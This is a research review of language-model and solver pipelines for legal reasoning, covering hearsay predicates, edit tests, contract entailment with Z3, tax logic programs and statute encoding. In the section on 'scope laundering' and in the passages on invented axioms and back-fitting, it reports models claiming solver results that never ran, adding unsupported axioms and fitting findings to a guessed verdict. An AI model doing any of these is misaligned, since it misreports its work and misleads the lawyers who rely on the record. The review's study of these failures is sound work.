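
In a solver-concluded pipeline, ordinary code can copy the predicates into the formula. This guarantees that the conclusion depends on them, so an edit test on this step would only check the software for bugs. The guarantee is weaker if a model writes the request to the solver, because the model may copy the findings incorrectly, as the small models did with their checklists. There is no guarantee if the model only claims to have a solver's result, as in one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested.

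The guarantee also covers only the last step. If the reviewer edits the explanation to read "Martin smiled out of nerves" but leaves the predicate marked true, the conclusion remains "hearsay" because the solver uses only the label. If she instead decides that the model identified the wrong statement and corrects the term, the pipeline must extract the predicates again, and a model given the whole case may return the same findings as before.

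Edit tests would therefore also be useful between term identification and predicate extraction in a pipeline where a solver draws the conclusion. They would be harder to score, because the formula determines what follows from the predicates but not which predicates hold of a newly chosen statement. A lawyer would have to supply the expected findings.

### Tests on legal questions

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of changing a step in legal reasoning. The researchers put flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. Their 7,186 questions include 1,082 multiple-choice questions on law. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed passages, each leading to a particular wrong option. The researchers scored only cases in which that option differed from the one the tested model had supported without the flawed passage.

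To pass, a model had to give reasoning and an answer that agreed with each other, both with and without the inserted passage. The passage also had to change the option that the reasoning or the answer supported. The model could depart from an earlier step if it identified the step and explained why. It could therefore pass with its original answer if it first followed the flawed reasoning and then explicitly rejected it. A common failure was switching back without saying so.

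Twelve open-weight reasoning models passed an average of 70% of the time on law, the highest of the seven tasks, compared with 50% across all seven. Individual models ranged from 40% to 91% on law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model can continue coherently from a flawed start in law because legal questions allow several defensible arguments, whereas in mathematics it has to repair the error to reach an answer. The 70% does not measure how often legal conclusions follow from findings, because the models wrote free-form reasoning and could pass without following the edit.

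Two other results matter when choosing a model. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness after the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks. In the two model families where they could compare training methods, adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers lowered the pass rate across the tasks, from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other.

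Sadhu and colleagues changed the authority in the question, and FACET, a study they cite, changes the facts of US tort cases. *LegalReasoner* (2025) instead alters the steps themselves, by checking a model's reasoning about Hong Kong cases and correcting the errors it finds. This raised agreement with the courts' decisions from 72.37 to 80.27 for Llama-3.1-70B. The corrections evidently improved some outcomes, but an average cannot show whether each conclusion changed when its corrected step required it to.

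The hearsay rule would suit an edit test well because its formula gives the required answer after every edit. Some edits should leave the conclusion unchanged. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. Changing the finding on residency reverses an approval, but it leaves a rejection in place if the applicant has no job. They edit evidence in contract and eligibility cases, not recorded findings, but they also calculate what the rule would decide for each possible state of one condition while the others stay the same. A legal edit test needs that calculation to determine the correct conclusion after each edit.

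For hearsay, making one of five true predicates false must change the conclusion. If two predicates are false, making only one true must not change it. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that changed its answer after every edit would score perfectly on the first kind. The tester should also rerun some cases unedited to measure how often the answer changes anyway.

LegalBench has 41 items whose correct answer is hearsay. If a pipeline marked all five predicates true in each of them, changing one predicate at a time would produce 205 edits that require a new conclusion. Many edits to the remaining items would leave the correct conclusion unchanged. Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 pipeline, in which a model draws the conclusion, would be a suitable system to test.

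## Does a solver apply the rule, or does the model only say so?

If a pipeline is meant to reach its conclusion with a solver, its guarantee holds only if the solver actually ran. In a study of non-disclosure agreements that appeared at an ICML 2026 workshop on AI and law, Wang and colleagues compared the verdicts five models gave from logical formulas with the Z3 solver's verdicts on the same formulas.

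### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Each item in the study pairs a premise P, taken from a contract, with a hypothesis H about what the contract provides. Z3's test of whether formulas can all be true together gives three possible verdicts (¬ means "not"):

- P entails H if P ∧ ¬H cannot be true.
- P contradicts H if P ∧ H cannot be true.
- P is neutral on H in all other cases.

Suppose a clause forbids the recipient to disclose confidential information to third parties. The clause entails that the recipient must not disclose the information to them, and it contradicts the statement that the recipient may. It is neutral on whether the recipient may store the information securely, because it could hold whether or not the contract permits storage.

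A neutral verdict can also mean that the clause supports the hypothesis only under an unstated assumption. One clause in the study lets the recipient use information solely "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer might well accept this, but the strict verdict is neutral because the clause does not say that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

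The items come from ContractNLI, where legally trained annotators first labelled them. When Wang and colleagues relabelled them under the strict definitions, 71 items moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Only 18 moved out of neutral. The published totals imply that the original annotators had marked 210 items as entailment, so about a third of those conclusions relied on something the clause did not state. Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, stress that the original labels were not errors, since a lawyer may reasonably bring in such assumptions.

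The two people who applied the strict definitions agreed on 81.0% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mainly over whether an item was entailment or neutral, and a logician settled those cases. The distinction can be fine. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", but the statement that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information has the final label neutral. Another strict reader could argue for entailment because speaking is obviously a way of disclosing information.

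The paper gives three sample sizes. The text mentions 400 relabelled items, but the final labels add up to 500 (153 entailment, 52 contradiction and 295 neutral), and the difference is unexplained. The researchers then added reworded hypotheses that no longer needed the missing assumption, which brought the total to 610. The totals of 500 and 610 are compatible. If all 110 additions were entailments or contradictions, as their design implies, the 295 neutral items make up 48% of the 610, which matches the score the paper gives for always answering "neutral".

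### From clause to verdict

The model first selects the parts of the premise that are relevant to the hypothesis. It then aligns the predicates. For example, "hand over" in the clause and "disclose" in the hypothesis become one predicate, because Z3 would otherwise treat them as unrelated symbols. Finally, the model translates both texts into logic. Under its instructions, it must also write the assumptions from the contract's legal context as explicit logical statements.

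Wang and colleagues compared four ways of reaching a verdict. With the simple prompt, the model received the annotators' guidelines and classified the text directly. With the structured prompt, it received instructions for the formal steps but still gave only a verdict. In the third condition, it produced the formulas and then classified the text itself. In the fourth, the Z3 solver ran the formulas. The table shows the accuracy of each method.

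| Model | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Model classifies from formulas | Z3 runs formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

All five models scored higher when they classified the items themselves than when Z3 classified them. With formulas from DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama, Z3 did no better or barely better than a program that always answers "neutral".

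### Why the less rigorous route can score higher

Part of the gap comes from broken code. Z3 can give a verdict only if the program runs, whereas a model can give one either way. For DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen, the published figures are consistent only if each unusable program counted as a wrong answer. Among the programs that ran, Z3's accuracy was about 59% for DeepSeek, 64% for GPT-OSS and 57% for Qwen. Counting only these programs removes most of the gap for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS but leaves a 12-point gap for Qwen. The comparison is rough because the items with usable code may have been easier.

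A model can also answer correctly despite a poor translation. If it fails to align the predicates and writes "Shares" for the clause but "Discloses" for the hypothesis, Z3 finds no connection and returns neutral. The model can read the two names as English words and answer "entailment", as the annotators did. It probably also had the contract text in its prompt, since the structured condition used the same prompt and required a verdict on the text. For every model except Claude, the correct label was entailment but Z3 returned neutral on 15% to 27% of all items.

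Wang and colleagues attribute the models' higher accuracy to implicit assumptions that the contract does not support. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they scored the answers against strict labels. A model that adds an unsupported assumption to a neutral item and answers "entailment" gets that item wrong. The models' advantage over Z3 must come largely from items where the text supported a definite verdict but the formulas did not capture that support or did not run.

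The paper's figures for Claude, the strongest model, conflict. In the accuracy table, the model scores 83.0% and the solver 74.5%. But a separate breakdown lists errors that add up to 19.8% for the model and 12.0% for the solver, which would mean accuracies of 80.2% and 88.0%. Until these figures are reconciled, the Claude result is weak evidence that the less rigorous route, letting the model apply the rule, is more accurate.

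### Scope laundering

Wang and colleagues use "scope laundering" to mean that a model presents a definite verdict as the solver's, although Z3 returns neutral when it runs the formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without invalid inputs. The paper does not specify what these are percentages of. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate by almost 24 points, but only 15.6% of its items ended with unusable code, so the rates are probably not shares of all items. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that Qwen laundered its verdict on half of the clauses.

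The models probably had no way to run a solver, although the term suggests that they could have done so and did not. According to the paper, the researchers prompted each model to classify the item "by running the solver". But they print only the simple prompt, and they mention no tool with which a model could execute code. They ran the Z3 programs themselves and returned any error messages to the model for correction.

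In that case, the model produced every verdict in the third condition itself, including those that matched Z3's. The laundering rate counts only the verdicts that differed from Z3's, so it understates how often a reader would wrongly credit a solver. It also reveals little about the models' honesty, because the instruction asked for something they could not do, though the honest reply would have been that they could not run the program. If the models did have a code tool, the result would be more troubling, because they would have reported a result without running an available check.

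In both cases, the remedy is for the agency's software, not the model, to call the solver and save the exact formulas with the solver's raw output, so that anyone can run the formulas again.

A laundered verdict can still be right about the contract, because Z3's neutral verdict is wrong if the translation lost a connection that the clause contains. But a lawyer who wrongly believes that a solver has proved the entailment may not reread the clause.

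Models also made the opposite mistake, missing a definite verdict that Z3 correctly returned, in between 0.7% (GPT-OSS) and 4.4% (Claude) of cases. Wang and colleagues trace these failures to conditions nested inside the formulas, such as a statement about every item within a statement that some item exists.

### Bad formulas in a real solver

Running the solver does not help if the formulas misstate the contract. One clause in the study requires either party to return all materials on request within a number of days that the contract leaves blank. The hypothesis is that the receiving party may keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying it. When the model translated the clause and the hypothesis into formulas, it added several axioms (statements the solver takes as true) that the clause did not support. These axioms covered permissions, duties to return materials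 and obligations that survive the agreement.

The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the model to write out assumptions from the legal context, while the annotators' guidelines ruled out assuming any legal knowledge beyond the text. A model that followed its instructions could therefore add a reasonable legal assumption and lose a point for it.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 non-legal logic problems and found related errors, but no systematic attempt to force proofs through. GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms while writing a proof. Comparing the proof with the model's earlier formalisation could reveal this. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the start, so its later steps were consistent with one another and the comparison detected nothing.

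In the contract study, many programs also failed to run. Wang and colleagues gave each model three attempts to repair its code, after which the share of unusable programs was zero for Claude, 6.1% for GPT-OSS, 15.6% for Qwen, 23.6% for DeepSeek and 28.7% for Llama. These figures include programs whose premises contradicted each other, which they were right to reject. No situation makes contradictory premises true, so by the definitions above such premises would both entail and contradict every hypothesis.

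A program that does not run is less dangerous than an invented axiom. The system can report the failed run and pass the case to a person, whereas an invented axiom produces a verdict that looks ordinary.

### Translating the formulas back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to detect bad translations without a correct one for comparison. A model translates a rule into logic. A second call, which does not see the original rule, translates the formula back into English, and a third translates that English into logic again. Z3 then checks whether one formula can be true while the other is false. If not, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. Otherwise, a model judges which translation went wrong and another call redoes it, for up to three rounds.

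The researchers tested 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model and the statute, 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules passed the equivalence check at first, and 78.9% to 85.7% passed after repair. To check the meaning separately, a small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. If it classed the two texts as unrelated or contradictory, the researchers called this drift. Drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the equivalence check as among rules that passed.

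About 16% of the passing rules still showed drift. As Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, the method also misses conditions dropped in the first translation, because the back-translation will lack them too and the two formulas will match. An invented axiom could pass in the same way, because the back-translation would state it and the third call would put it into the new formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about program code, likewise cautions that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct first translation.

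After repair, the number of passes across both models and both statutes rose from 258 to 378 out of 453, but the number of rules with drift fell only from 86 to 80. Many of the early failures may therefore have come from the second or third translation rather than the first formula. A small human check also suggests this. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and eight of the 11 failing ones faithful. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. A failed round trip gives a reviewer a reason to read the translation, but it does not show that the translation is wrong.

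### Asking a lawyer about the missing assumption

In another reply, Wang and Gilpin accept that solvers will often return "neutral" and propose using that verdict to direct a lawyer's attention. The system would compute the smallest set of additional assumptions needed for a definite verdict, then ask a lawyer whether contract law or the context establishes them. In the example about permitted use, the question would be whether the agreement states the purpose for which the information was disclosed. If the lawyer answers yes, the hypothesis follows and the record shows who supplied the assumption; otherwise, the contract leaves the matter open.

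This would leave the legal judgement to someone entitled to make it, without requiring her to list all the relevant background law in advance. Wang and Gilpin have not yet tested the proposal with lawyers. The proposal also needs to restrict which assumptions the system may suggest. Otherwise the system could suggest the hypothesis itself, which is always sufficient to prove the hypothesis, and a lawyer would learn nothing from being asked whether the conclusion is true.

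The proposal handles missing assumptions better than invented ones. If the model has added a false axiom about surviving obligations, Z3 may return a definite verdict, and the system would then not ask the lawyer anything. Z3 may also return a neutral verdict because the translation uses two names for the same predicate. The lawyer would then receive a question that seems to be about the contract but is really about the translation's vocabulary.

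### Logic programs for tax

The best results for real solvers come from tax law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three methods on 100 invented cases from the SARA collection, each asking how much tax a person owes. In the first, the model read the statutes and calculated the tax directly. In the second, the model translated the relevant rules and the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog engine calculated the tax. In the third, people had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases and their hand-made translations as examples. When a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

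| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-coded rules and examples | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Model translates rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 | Hand-coded rules and examples | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
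| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Model translates rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-coded rules and examples | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The break-even price is what a provider would have to charge per return to cover its customers' losses. It includes all overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on substantial underpayments, and $270, the average cost of filing, for each case the system declines. A few large mistakes can make up most of it. With hand-coded rules, GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5, but its break-even price was about 16 times as high, with a margin of error larger than the price.

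When GPT-5 translated both the rules and the facts, it gave fewer correct answers than when it answered directly, but also fewer wrong ones, because it left 34 cases unanswered. For a taxpayer, no answer is often better than a confident wrong one. But the system gives no answer only when the program fails to produce one in the right form. If a mistranslated program runs, it still produces an exact sum, and GPT-5 produced nine wrong sums with hand-coded rules.

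Jurayj and colleagues also tried running a method twice and accepting only matching answers. For GPT-5 with hand-coded rules, this reduced wrong answers from nine to six, which suggests that two similar runs often repeat a mistake. Requiring GPT-4.1's direct answer to match its answer with hand-coded rules eliminated wrong answers but left 53 cases unanswered.

Jurayj and colleagues claim that a taxpayer or auditor can inspect the program "with a guarantee" that the decision followed its steps. As in the hearsay pipeline, that guarantee covers the calculation but not the model's reading of the facts.

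Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, give a further reason to prefer the solver. They found signs that models had memorised parts of SARA, which would inflate their direct scores. They therefore changed the numbers in the rules and cases and reworded other cases, and they report that systems with a solver coped better with the changes. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the test, because the solver received each changed rule as ready-made code, while a model working alone had to read it as text. (Their summary of Jurayj and colleagues' results understates the hand-coded method. It lists 50 correct answers for GPT-5, a figure that belongs to a stricter variant requiring two methods to agree.)

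Tax calculation also avoids much of the difficulty with the contracts. SARA uses nine sections of the US tax code that were edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, so a translator seldom has to decide what the text leaves unsaid. The most accurate method for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also required people to translate those sections into Prolog by hand first, which Jurayj and colleagues call a constraining assumption.

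## How much legal judgement stays inside the predicates and the encoded rule?

The tax rules in SARA had lost most of their ambiguity before anyone translated them. Most legal rules are still ambiguous, so a pipeline has to resolve the ambiguity somewhere. The developer resolves some of it by defining the predicates and joining them in a formula, and the model resolves more by deciding which predicates hold. Most of the legal judgement is therefore over before the solver starts.

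### The comparison missing from the hearsay formula

In the formula that Sadowski and Chudziak published in 2025, a stands for the factual claim that a statement makes. It appears in only one condition, HasAssertion(s, a). The condition about purpose, ProvesTruth(s, l), includes the statement and the legal issue but not the claim. Deciding that condition requires comparing what the speaker claimed with what the party wants to prove, and the formula does not represent this comparison. The model makes the comparison and outputs "true" or "false", which the solver combines with four other labels. The 2026 version has the same gap.

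The gap matters when a reviewer corrects the record. Suppose she decides that Martin's nod only meant "I heard you", so a should read "Martin heard the question". Nobody is offering the nod to prove that he heard the question, so the nod is no longer hearsay. But ProvesTruth(s, l) is still labelled "true", and the solver will keep returning "hearsay" until the model extracts that predicate again.

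A finer split puts the comparison into the record. Let f be the fact that the party wants to prove with the statement:

ProvesTruth(s, a) ↔ ∃f (OfferedToProve(s, f) ∧ NeedsTruth(s, a, f))

NeedsTruth holds when the statement supports f only if a is true. The table applies this to four examples used so far.

| Evidence | Claim made (a) | Fact to prove (f) | Must a be true to support f? |
|---|---|---|---|
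| Susan's remark | Tom was in town | Tom was in town | Yes |
| Martin's nod | Martin punched James | Martin punched James | Yes |
| Arthur's remark to Bill | Arthur thinks Mary robbed the bank | Arthur knew English | No |
| The caretaker's message | The alarm is dead | The landlord had been warned | No |

A lawyer can now see whether she disagrees about what the other side is trying to prove or about how the statement would prove it. The parties' filings will often settle what they are trying to prove.

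But the wording of f can decide the case. If the tenant's aim is recorded as proving that the landlord "had been warned", the message serves her purpose whether or not the alarm worked. If it is recorded as proving that he "knew that the alarm was dead", the alarm must have been dead, because nobody can know something false. Careful people might describe her purpose either way. The finer split makes the purpose predicate easier to check, but moves some of the judgement into the earlier step of writing down f.

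### A predicate that contains the verdict

The clinical-trials task in Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 study is to decide whether a claim about who may join a trial follows from the trial's criteria. A single predicate, FollowsFromPremise, covers that whole question, and the rule returns "entailment" when the model has marked it true. The rule's other two conditions presumably only confirm that there is a claim and a set of criteria. A reader of the findings therefore learns that the model marked the claim as following from the criteria, but not why.

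One trial excludes people with known claustrophobia, and the claim is that patients with an irrational fear of confined spaces are not eligible. A more detailed record would list the exclusion, the condition named in the claim, and a finding that the two are the same. A doctor could then object that not every such fear is claustrophobia. In the actual design, the model may mention the synonym in its explanation, but the solver never uses it.

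This task also produced the solver's largest gain, about 20 points of F1 over a model that drew the conclusion itself. Sadowski and Chudziak infer that even simple rules benefit from external verification, but this task had almost no rule to apply, and a program that printed the predicate would have done as well as the solver. The gain probably comes from preventing the last model call from changing the earlier finding. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 55.9 with the solver but only 8.2 when it drew the conclusion itself, which means that it identified at most four of the 47 claims that did follow.

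### Where splitting has to stop

If coarse predicates hide judgement, a developer might keep dividing them until only plain facts remain. The predicate "is a statement" shows how far that can go. The definition in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* lists spoken assertions, written assertions and "nonverbal conduct, if the person intended it as an assertion". A teaching sheet from Indiana University turns this into separate questions: whether a person made the statement, whether the words assert anything and, for conduct, whether the person intended it as an assertion. As a formula:

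IsStatement(s) ↔ MadeByPerson(s) ∧ (AssertsInWords(s) ∨ (Conduct(s) ∧ IntendedAsAssertion(s)))

Whoever writes even this small formula has to choose between two readings of the rule. The comma before "if" allows the condition about intention to cover spoken and written words as well as conduct, but the teaching sheet applies it only to conduct.

Two of the new predicates are trivial for Martin, since he is a person and a nod is conduct. The dispute is now entirely about IntendedAsAssertion, and the rule gives little help with it. *Assertion and Hearsay*, a law review article, points out that Rule 801 depends on the word "assertion" but doesn't define it, and that some jurisdictions define hearsay more broadly.

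The developer could divide the predicate again, by asking whether Martin heard the question, whether a nod usually means "yes" where he lives, and whether he meant the officer to take it as a "yes". A witness could help with the first two questions, but the answer to both might be yes for a nervous man who nodded without intending to answer. The third question restates the original one. From here on, the smaller findings are only evidence of Martin's intention, so no formula built from them alone will be right in every case. Splitting a predicate is useful as long as the parts together mean the same as the whole.

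The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty about whether a general word covers borderline cases. In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether the ban covers a bicycle or a toy car, so someone has to decide with the purpose of the ban in mind.

Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge open texture in both papers, citing Bench-Capon and Visser's *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* (1997). They answer that experts can refine the definitions as interpretations change. Their 2026 definition of a communicative act shows how refinement can help. It lists "purposeful actions (e.g., nodding)", which settles most of Martin's case in advance and leaves the model to decide only whether he nodded on purpose. The definition does not mention a shrug or a thumbs-up emoji.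 An expert can add those too, but the model will still have to judge any gesture that is not listed.

### When no rule fixes the answer

Sadowski and Chudziak used the DDXPlus dataset to test their pipeline on diagnosing upper respiratory tract infections, where the findings do not determine the conclusion. The pipeline's F1 was 0.145, against 0.979 for few-shot prompting. According to them, the model extracted the symptoms and the patient's history correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. Choosing between them depends on how common each pattern is. The solved examples in the few-shot prompt conveyed this, but the logical rule could not express it.

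The result raises a concern about auditing as well as accuracy, because a reviewer who checked such a record would see that the findings were true and the deduction valid, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

Some legal standards have the same structure. US bankruptcy law forgives a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests that courts use. Most federal circuits follow the *Brunner* test, under which a debtor must prove that she could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this situation is likely to last, and that she has made good-faith efforts to repay. A formula can join those conditions with "and", although "minimal" and "good faith" still need judgement. Under the other test, used in the First and Eighth Circuits, judges consider the debtor's resources, her necessary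 expenses and "any other relevant facts and circumstances". Nobody can list the predicates for that last item in advance, and the test does not fix how much weight each fact has.

### Fitting the findings to a guessed verdict

A model that is given the facts, the predicates and the legal question can guess the verdict before it marks any predicate. It may then mark the predicates to fit that guess, much as the legal realists thought judges worked back from a hunch. This back-fitting leaves a consistent record, because the solver correctly derives the verdict from findings that were chosen to support it.

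In the Martin example, the model evidently made its findings with the hearsay rule in view, since it explained that the location of Martin's nod satisfied "the out-of-court requirement for hearsay analysis". It could therefore have back-fitted its findings to a conclusion it had already reached, though the example doesn't show that it did. The purpose predicate leaves the most room for this. A model that has already classified a statement as hearsay can usually find some reason to say that a party is offering it for its truth, but it would struggle to justify a finding that a conversation in the street took place in court.

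A blind extraction test could measure the effect. The tester would extract the predicates twice from the same cases. In the ordinary run, the model would see the rule, the issue and all the definitions. In the blind run, the model would answer each question in a separate call, and the question would be worded neutrally, without mentioning hearsay or the other conditions. One question might be where Martin was when he nodded, and another whether he meant the nod as an answer. The tester would count how many findings differ between the two runs, then repeat the ordinary run to see how many differ by chance.

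LegalBench's 14 items about testimony at trial would be especially useful, because such testimony is not hearsay even when a party offers it for its truth. A model that guesses "not hearsay" might also mark the purpose predicate false. If it marked that predicate true in the blind run, the guess would probably explain the difference. None of the six conditions in Sadowski and Chudziak's 2026 study hides the rule in this way. Experiments on factored decomposition, in which models answered sub-questions in isolation, suggest that hiding the rule would reduce the influence of an expected answer but not eliminate it.

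Such a test would be hard to interpret for open-textured predicates. A person deciding whether a toy car is a vehicle will decide better if she knows that the rule protects a park. Similarly, a model told that it is applying hearsay law may properly read "statement" in its legal sense, while a blind call uses the everyday sense. A difference between the runs could therefore come from sound legal interpretation or from back-fitting. The test would give clearer results for predicates such as "made out of court", whose meaning depends less on the purpose of the rule. Hiding the question from the model may also fail, because many LegalBench items begin "On the issue of whether", which any model trained on evidence exercises is likely to recognise.

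In a related check, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) compared its own classification of the legal powers of oversight bodies in six countries with a language model's. The model classified the same bodies from the statutes in three separate runs, without seeing the paper's answers. All three runs agreed on 30 of the 36 findings, but they matched the paper exactly on only 53% of them, often choosing "partial" where the paper had "yes". They still reached the same overall conclusion, that exactly one of the six bodies could receive notice of a particular ongoing operation.

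This extraction test was not fully blind, because the model saw all the questions, including the one that settled the conclusion. But it shows that two substantially different sets of findings can support the same verdict, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the findings behind it are correct. Running the same model again is also a poor check, because the runs agreed with each other far more than with the people who had studied the statutes.

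Findings may also change when someone rewords a case or a definition. Sadowski and Chudziak warn that vague descriptions lead to inconsistent extractions, but they do not measure how often a reworded description changes a predicate. Kim and colleagues found that models gave contradictory answers to plain and negated questions, which suggests that rewording would change predicates fairly often with some models.

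Evidence from outside law suggests that better definitions help up to a point. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labelled 20 texts twice, once with the original instructions and once with clearer rules and more examples. The chance that two random labels for the same text would differ fell from 42% to 29%, but agreement with the researchers' coders rose less, from 60% to 66%.

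### An opposing party's own words

The record on Martin's nod is clear, and it is correct under the basic definition of hearsay. But it would lead to the wrong answer in the most likely trial, where James sues Martin and offers the nod as evidence against him. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it against them. The same applies to statements that the party adopted as true or authorised someone to make, and to statements by the party's employees about matters within the scope of their jobs.

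The answer therefore depends on who is suing whom, even when the nod, the officer and the accusation are the same. According to evidence notes from Indiana University, the complaint identifies the parties, and a party cannot use this exclusion to introduce his own statements. If James sues the owner of the bar where the fight took place, and Martin was only a customer, the exclusion does not apply and the nod is hearsay.

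The exclusion also affects the tenant's case. If she offers the caretaker's message to prove that the alarm was not working, the message is hearsay under the basic definition. But if the landlord employed the caretaker to look after the building, the message is probably an employee's statement under Rule 801(d)(2), and therefore not hearsay.

LegalBench does not test any of this, because all five groups of items concern the basic definition. Hazy Research, the Stanford group that publishes the task description, says it wrote the items by hand, drawing on casebook exercises. Martin's item does not identify the parties, so no model could work out from it whether the exclusion applies. LegalBench labels the item "hearsay", which is correct for an exercise about the definition. Rule 801(d) confusingly calls some statements that fit that definition "not hearsay", a choice that lawyers have criticised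 for decades.

A developer can add the exclusion to the formula:

Hearsay(s) ↔ BasicHearsay(s) ∧ ¬∃p (OpposingParty(p) ∧ OfferedAgainst(s, p) ∧ (MadeBy(s, p) ∨ AdoptedBy(s, p) ∨ …))

The dots stand for the remaining ways of attributing a statement to a party. The full rule also excludes some earlier statements by witnesses, so even this version is incomplete.

The new formula contains "not" and "or", whereas every rule in the 2026 experiments joined its conditions only with "and". Sadowski and Chudziak say they do not know whether their results extend to more complicated rules. The "not" also creates a technical problem with legal consequences, because OWL, the formal language they used in 2026, treats a missing entry as unknown, while many other systems treat it as false. They point out that a rule joined only by "and" fails either way.

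With the exclusion added, the treatment of missing entries does affect the result. Suppose the record does not indicate whether Martin is a party. A system that treats the missing entry as false will infer that he is not a party and return "hearsay". A system that treats it as unknown cannot establish that the exclusion fails, so it will not derive "hearsay". If the software reports every failure to derive hearsay as "not hearsay", as in the 2026 experiments, the two systems will give opposite answers from the same findings. Who should lose when the record is incomplete is a legal question about the burden of proof, but here the developer would decide it by choosing a formal language.

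Rules also change. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) includes amendments up to 1 December 2024 and gives the date each took effect. A pipeline needs the same information to apply the right version. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) examined 61 studies on these and related problems, and none combined finding the version of a law in force with translating statutes into code.

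### Fifteen programs from one statute

If a statute fully determined how it should be encoded, competent people who encoded it separately would write programs that behaved alike. Escher and colleagues tested this with 15 teams. Nine consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Each team turned an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that uses people's answers to questions about their debts to predict whether the excerpt applies to them.

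The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately, so this part should have been easy to encode. Only two of the 15 programs encoded it correctly, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought that a person could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. Other programs skipped the remaining questions about student loans once a user reported owing child support.

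The teams also handled "undue hardship" in very different ways.

| What the program did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user in the statute's own words | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left it out and treated all student debt as unforgivable | 1 | 0 |
| Replaced it with stricter, more definite conditions | 0 | 5 |
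| Referred the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

A program that asks users whether they face "undue hardship" doesn't change the law, but it makes them answer the legal question themselves. In a pipeline, the model would have to answer it, and the record would contain a single predicate that restates the dispute, as in the clinical-trials task. The law students tried to avoid this by finding conditions that a computer could apply, but replacing an open-textured predicate with one that is easy to check may change the law. Several replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which anyone can check against a debtor's income. Courts have forgiven the loans of people above that line, so the program would wrongly reject some of them.

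None of the programs used a language model, and the participants were students or recent graduates who had at most five hours. Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects. Six mixed teams are also too few to establish whether adding a lawyer reduces errors. In those teams, the law students often understood the rule but gave their partners incomplete outlines or flowcharts, and half of the law students took no part in testing the program.

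Even experienced coders disagree about how to translate a statute into logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three of them independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. They matched exactly on 0% to 10% of the terms and none of the rules. Counting encodings with the same meaning as matches raised agreement to about half of the terms and 3% of the rules. The paper concludes that every encoding is an interpretation and that only courts can supply an authoritative one, which they do only for provisions disputed before them. However, these figures measure agreement between formulas, and two different formulas can still give the same answer in most cases.

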